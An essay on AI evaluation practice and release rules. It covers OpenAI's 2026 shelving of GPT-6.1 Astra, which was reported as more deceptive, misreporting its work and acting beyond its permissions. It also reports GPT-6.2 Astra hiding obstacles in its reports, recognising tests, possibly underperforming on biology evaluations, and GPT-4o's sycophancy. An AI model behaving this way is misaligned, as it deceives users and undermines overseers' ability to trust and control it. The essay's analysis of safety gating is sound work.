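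When teams find problems late in development, some start over and others launch anyway. One data scientist said that when he reported such problems without a solution, his colleagues said they would push the product live and deal with the problems later. In his experience, nobody ever invested in fixing them.

Van der Maden and colleagues suggest three remedies. The first is to plan the evaluation while designing the product. For each component, the team writes down the most likely failure, how it would notice it, and what it could change. The same data scientist used system-theoretic process analysis. He listed the outcomes he wanted to avoid and the hazards that could cause them, then turned these into requirements. He linked every test to a requirement, so when a test failed, he knew which requirement the product hadn't met.

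The second remedy is to keep interpreting results throughout development. Successful teams kept shared logs of what they noticed and met for half an hour a week to update their criteria. They also asked experts to explain why an answer was wrong, not just mark it wrong. One team reported that keeping such records had saved it weeks.

The third is to change one thing at a time, measure the effect, and record whether to keep the change.

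These suggestions are sensible, but they come from interviews and related research, and the study didn't test whether teams that adopt them do better. The GPT-4o update shows a limit of the third suggestion. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and OpenAI thinks the trouble may have come from combining them. Six optional changes can produce 64 combinations, so a team can't test them all, but it can test the one it plans to release. If that fails, the team can run six more tests, leaving out a different change each time, to see when the problem goes away. This won't identify the cause if two of the changes would each produce the problem alone.

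### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

In September 2026, OpenAI made the opposite decision to the one about GPT-4o and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The reason was the model's poor results in internal alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend and stays within the limits they set. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking with the user.

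According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the new version was less "lazy", meaning less likely to slack off when a task became difficult. OpenAI had to weigh this improvement against the risk of unauthorised actions. An agent that keeps going when it meets an obstacle will finish more tasks, but it may also override limits that somebody set on purpose. A benchmark that scored only completed tasks could have rated the more dangerous version higher.

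Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and reporting its work. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which press reports did not name. Outsiders don't know the tests, the scores or the bar, so they can't tell whether OpenAI applied a rule set beforehand or judged the results when they came in. The decision to scrap the launch shows that propensity tests can stop a commercial release, whereas in 2025 OpenAI had used its deception tests mostly to track progress.

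OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than two months later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that, after a brief pause, the company had also resumed training its most capable models with their internet access cut off.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, has a section on "blocker deception", which apparently means hiding obstacles. The AI commentator thezvi quotes the card's main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. OpenAI therefore released a model that was worse than GPT-6 Astra in one aspect of honest reporting, after shelving another model partly because of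 how it reported its work. The new model's lapses may have been milder or rarer than the shelved model's, but outsiders cannot check without a published threshold.

Evaluators also disagreed about the new model's abilities. According to thezvi's summary, some of OpenAI's own biology tests showed a slight decline, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. In cyber tests, AISI placed the model at the frontier, but Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. Thezvi suspects that the model recognised some of the biology tests and underperformed. Another possible explanation is that the evaluators tested different skills or were more or less successful at eliciting them. Either way, a company deciding on safeguards should give the most weight to the strongest verified performance, because a weaker result on another test doesn't show that the model lacks the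 ability.

### Rules fixed in advance or judgement

The best argument for setting release rules in advance is that people interpret results differently once they want to launch. When a company has promised a product for October, its staff are more likely to blame the test for a narrow failure in September. One practitioner whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed feared that her coworkers might ignore a bad score they didn't like. If they had agreed beforehand what score would stop the release, they would at least have to break their own rule openly to launch anyway. Outsiders can also hold a company to a rule it has published.

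The best argument for judging each case individually is that rules cover only the flaws somebody thought to test for. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, but when OpenAI released a sycophantic update in April 2025, none of its launch tests measured it. A rule to release every update that passed those tests would also have allowed that release.

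Rules also block some sound models. Suppose a company runs 20 blocking tests, and each wrongly fails a sound model 2% of the time. If the errors are independent, a sound model will fail at least one test 33% of the time. The company could allow one retest with fresh prompts and block the release only if the model fails the same test twice. That would reduce the chance of blocking a sound model to under 1%, but a test that catches 90% of flawed models would then catch only 81%. For severe harms, it is safer to keep the block after the first failure and have someone read the outputs to see whether the test was at fault.

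The GPT-4o case shows that judgement can fail too. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the users' approval and made the wrong choice. A rule requiring a three-day investigation of any unexplained complaint from an experienced tester might have worked better, even without mentioning sycophancy.

A company can combine testers' judgement with blocking tests by letting judgement delay a release but not override a failed test. Any experienced tester could then start a short investigation, while a failed blocking test would stop the release however good the other results looked. If the test turned out to be faulty, someone outside the product team would explain the fault in writing, and the company would fix the test and run it again. The company could tighten a test's threshold at any time, but a looser threshold would apply only from the next model onwards.
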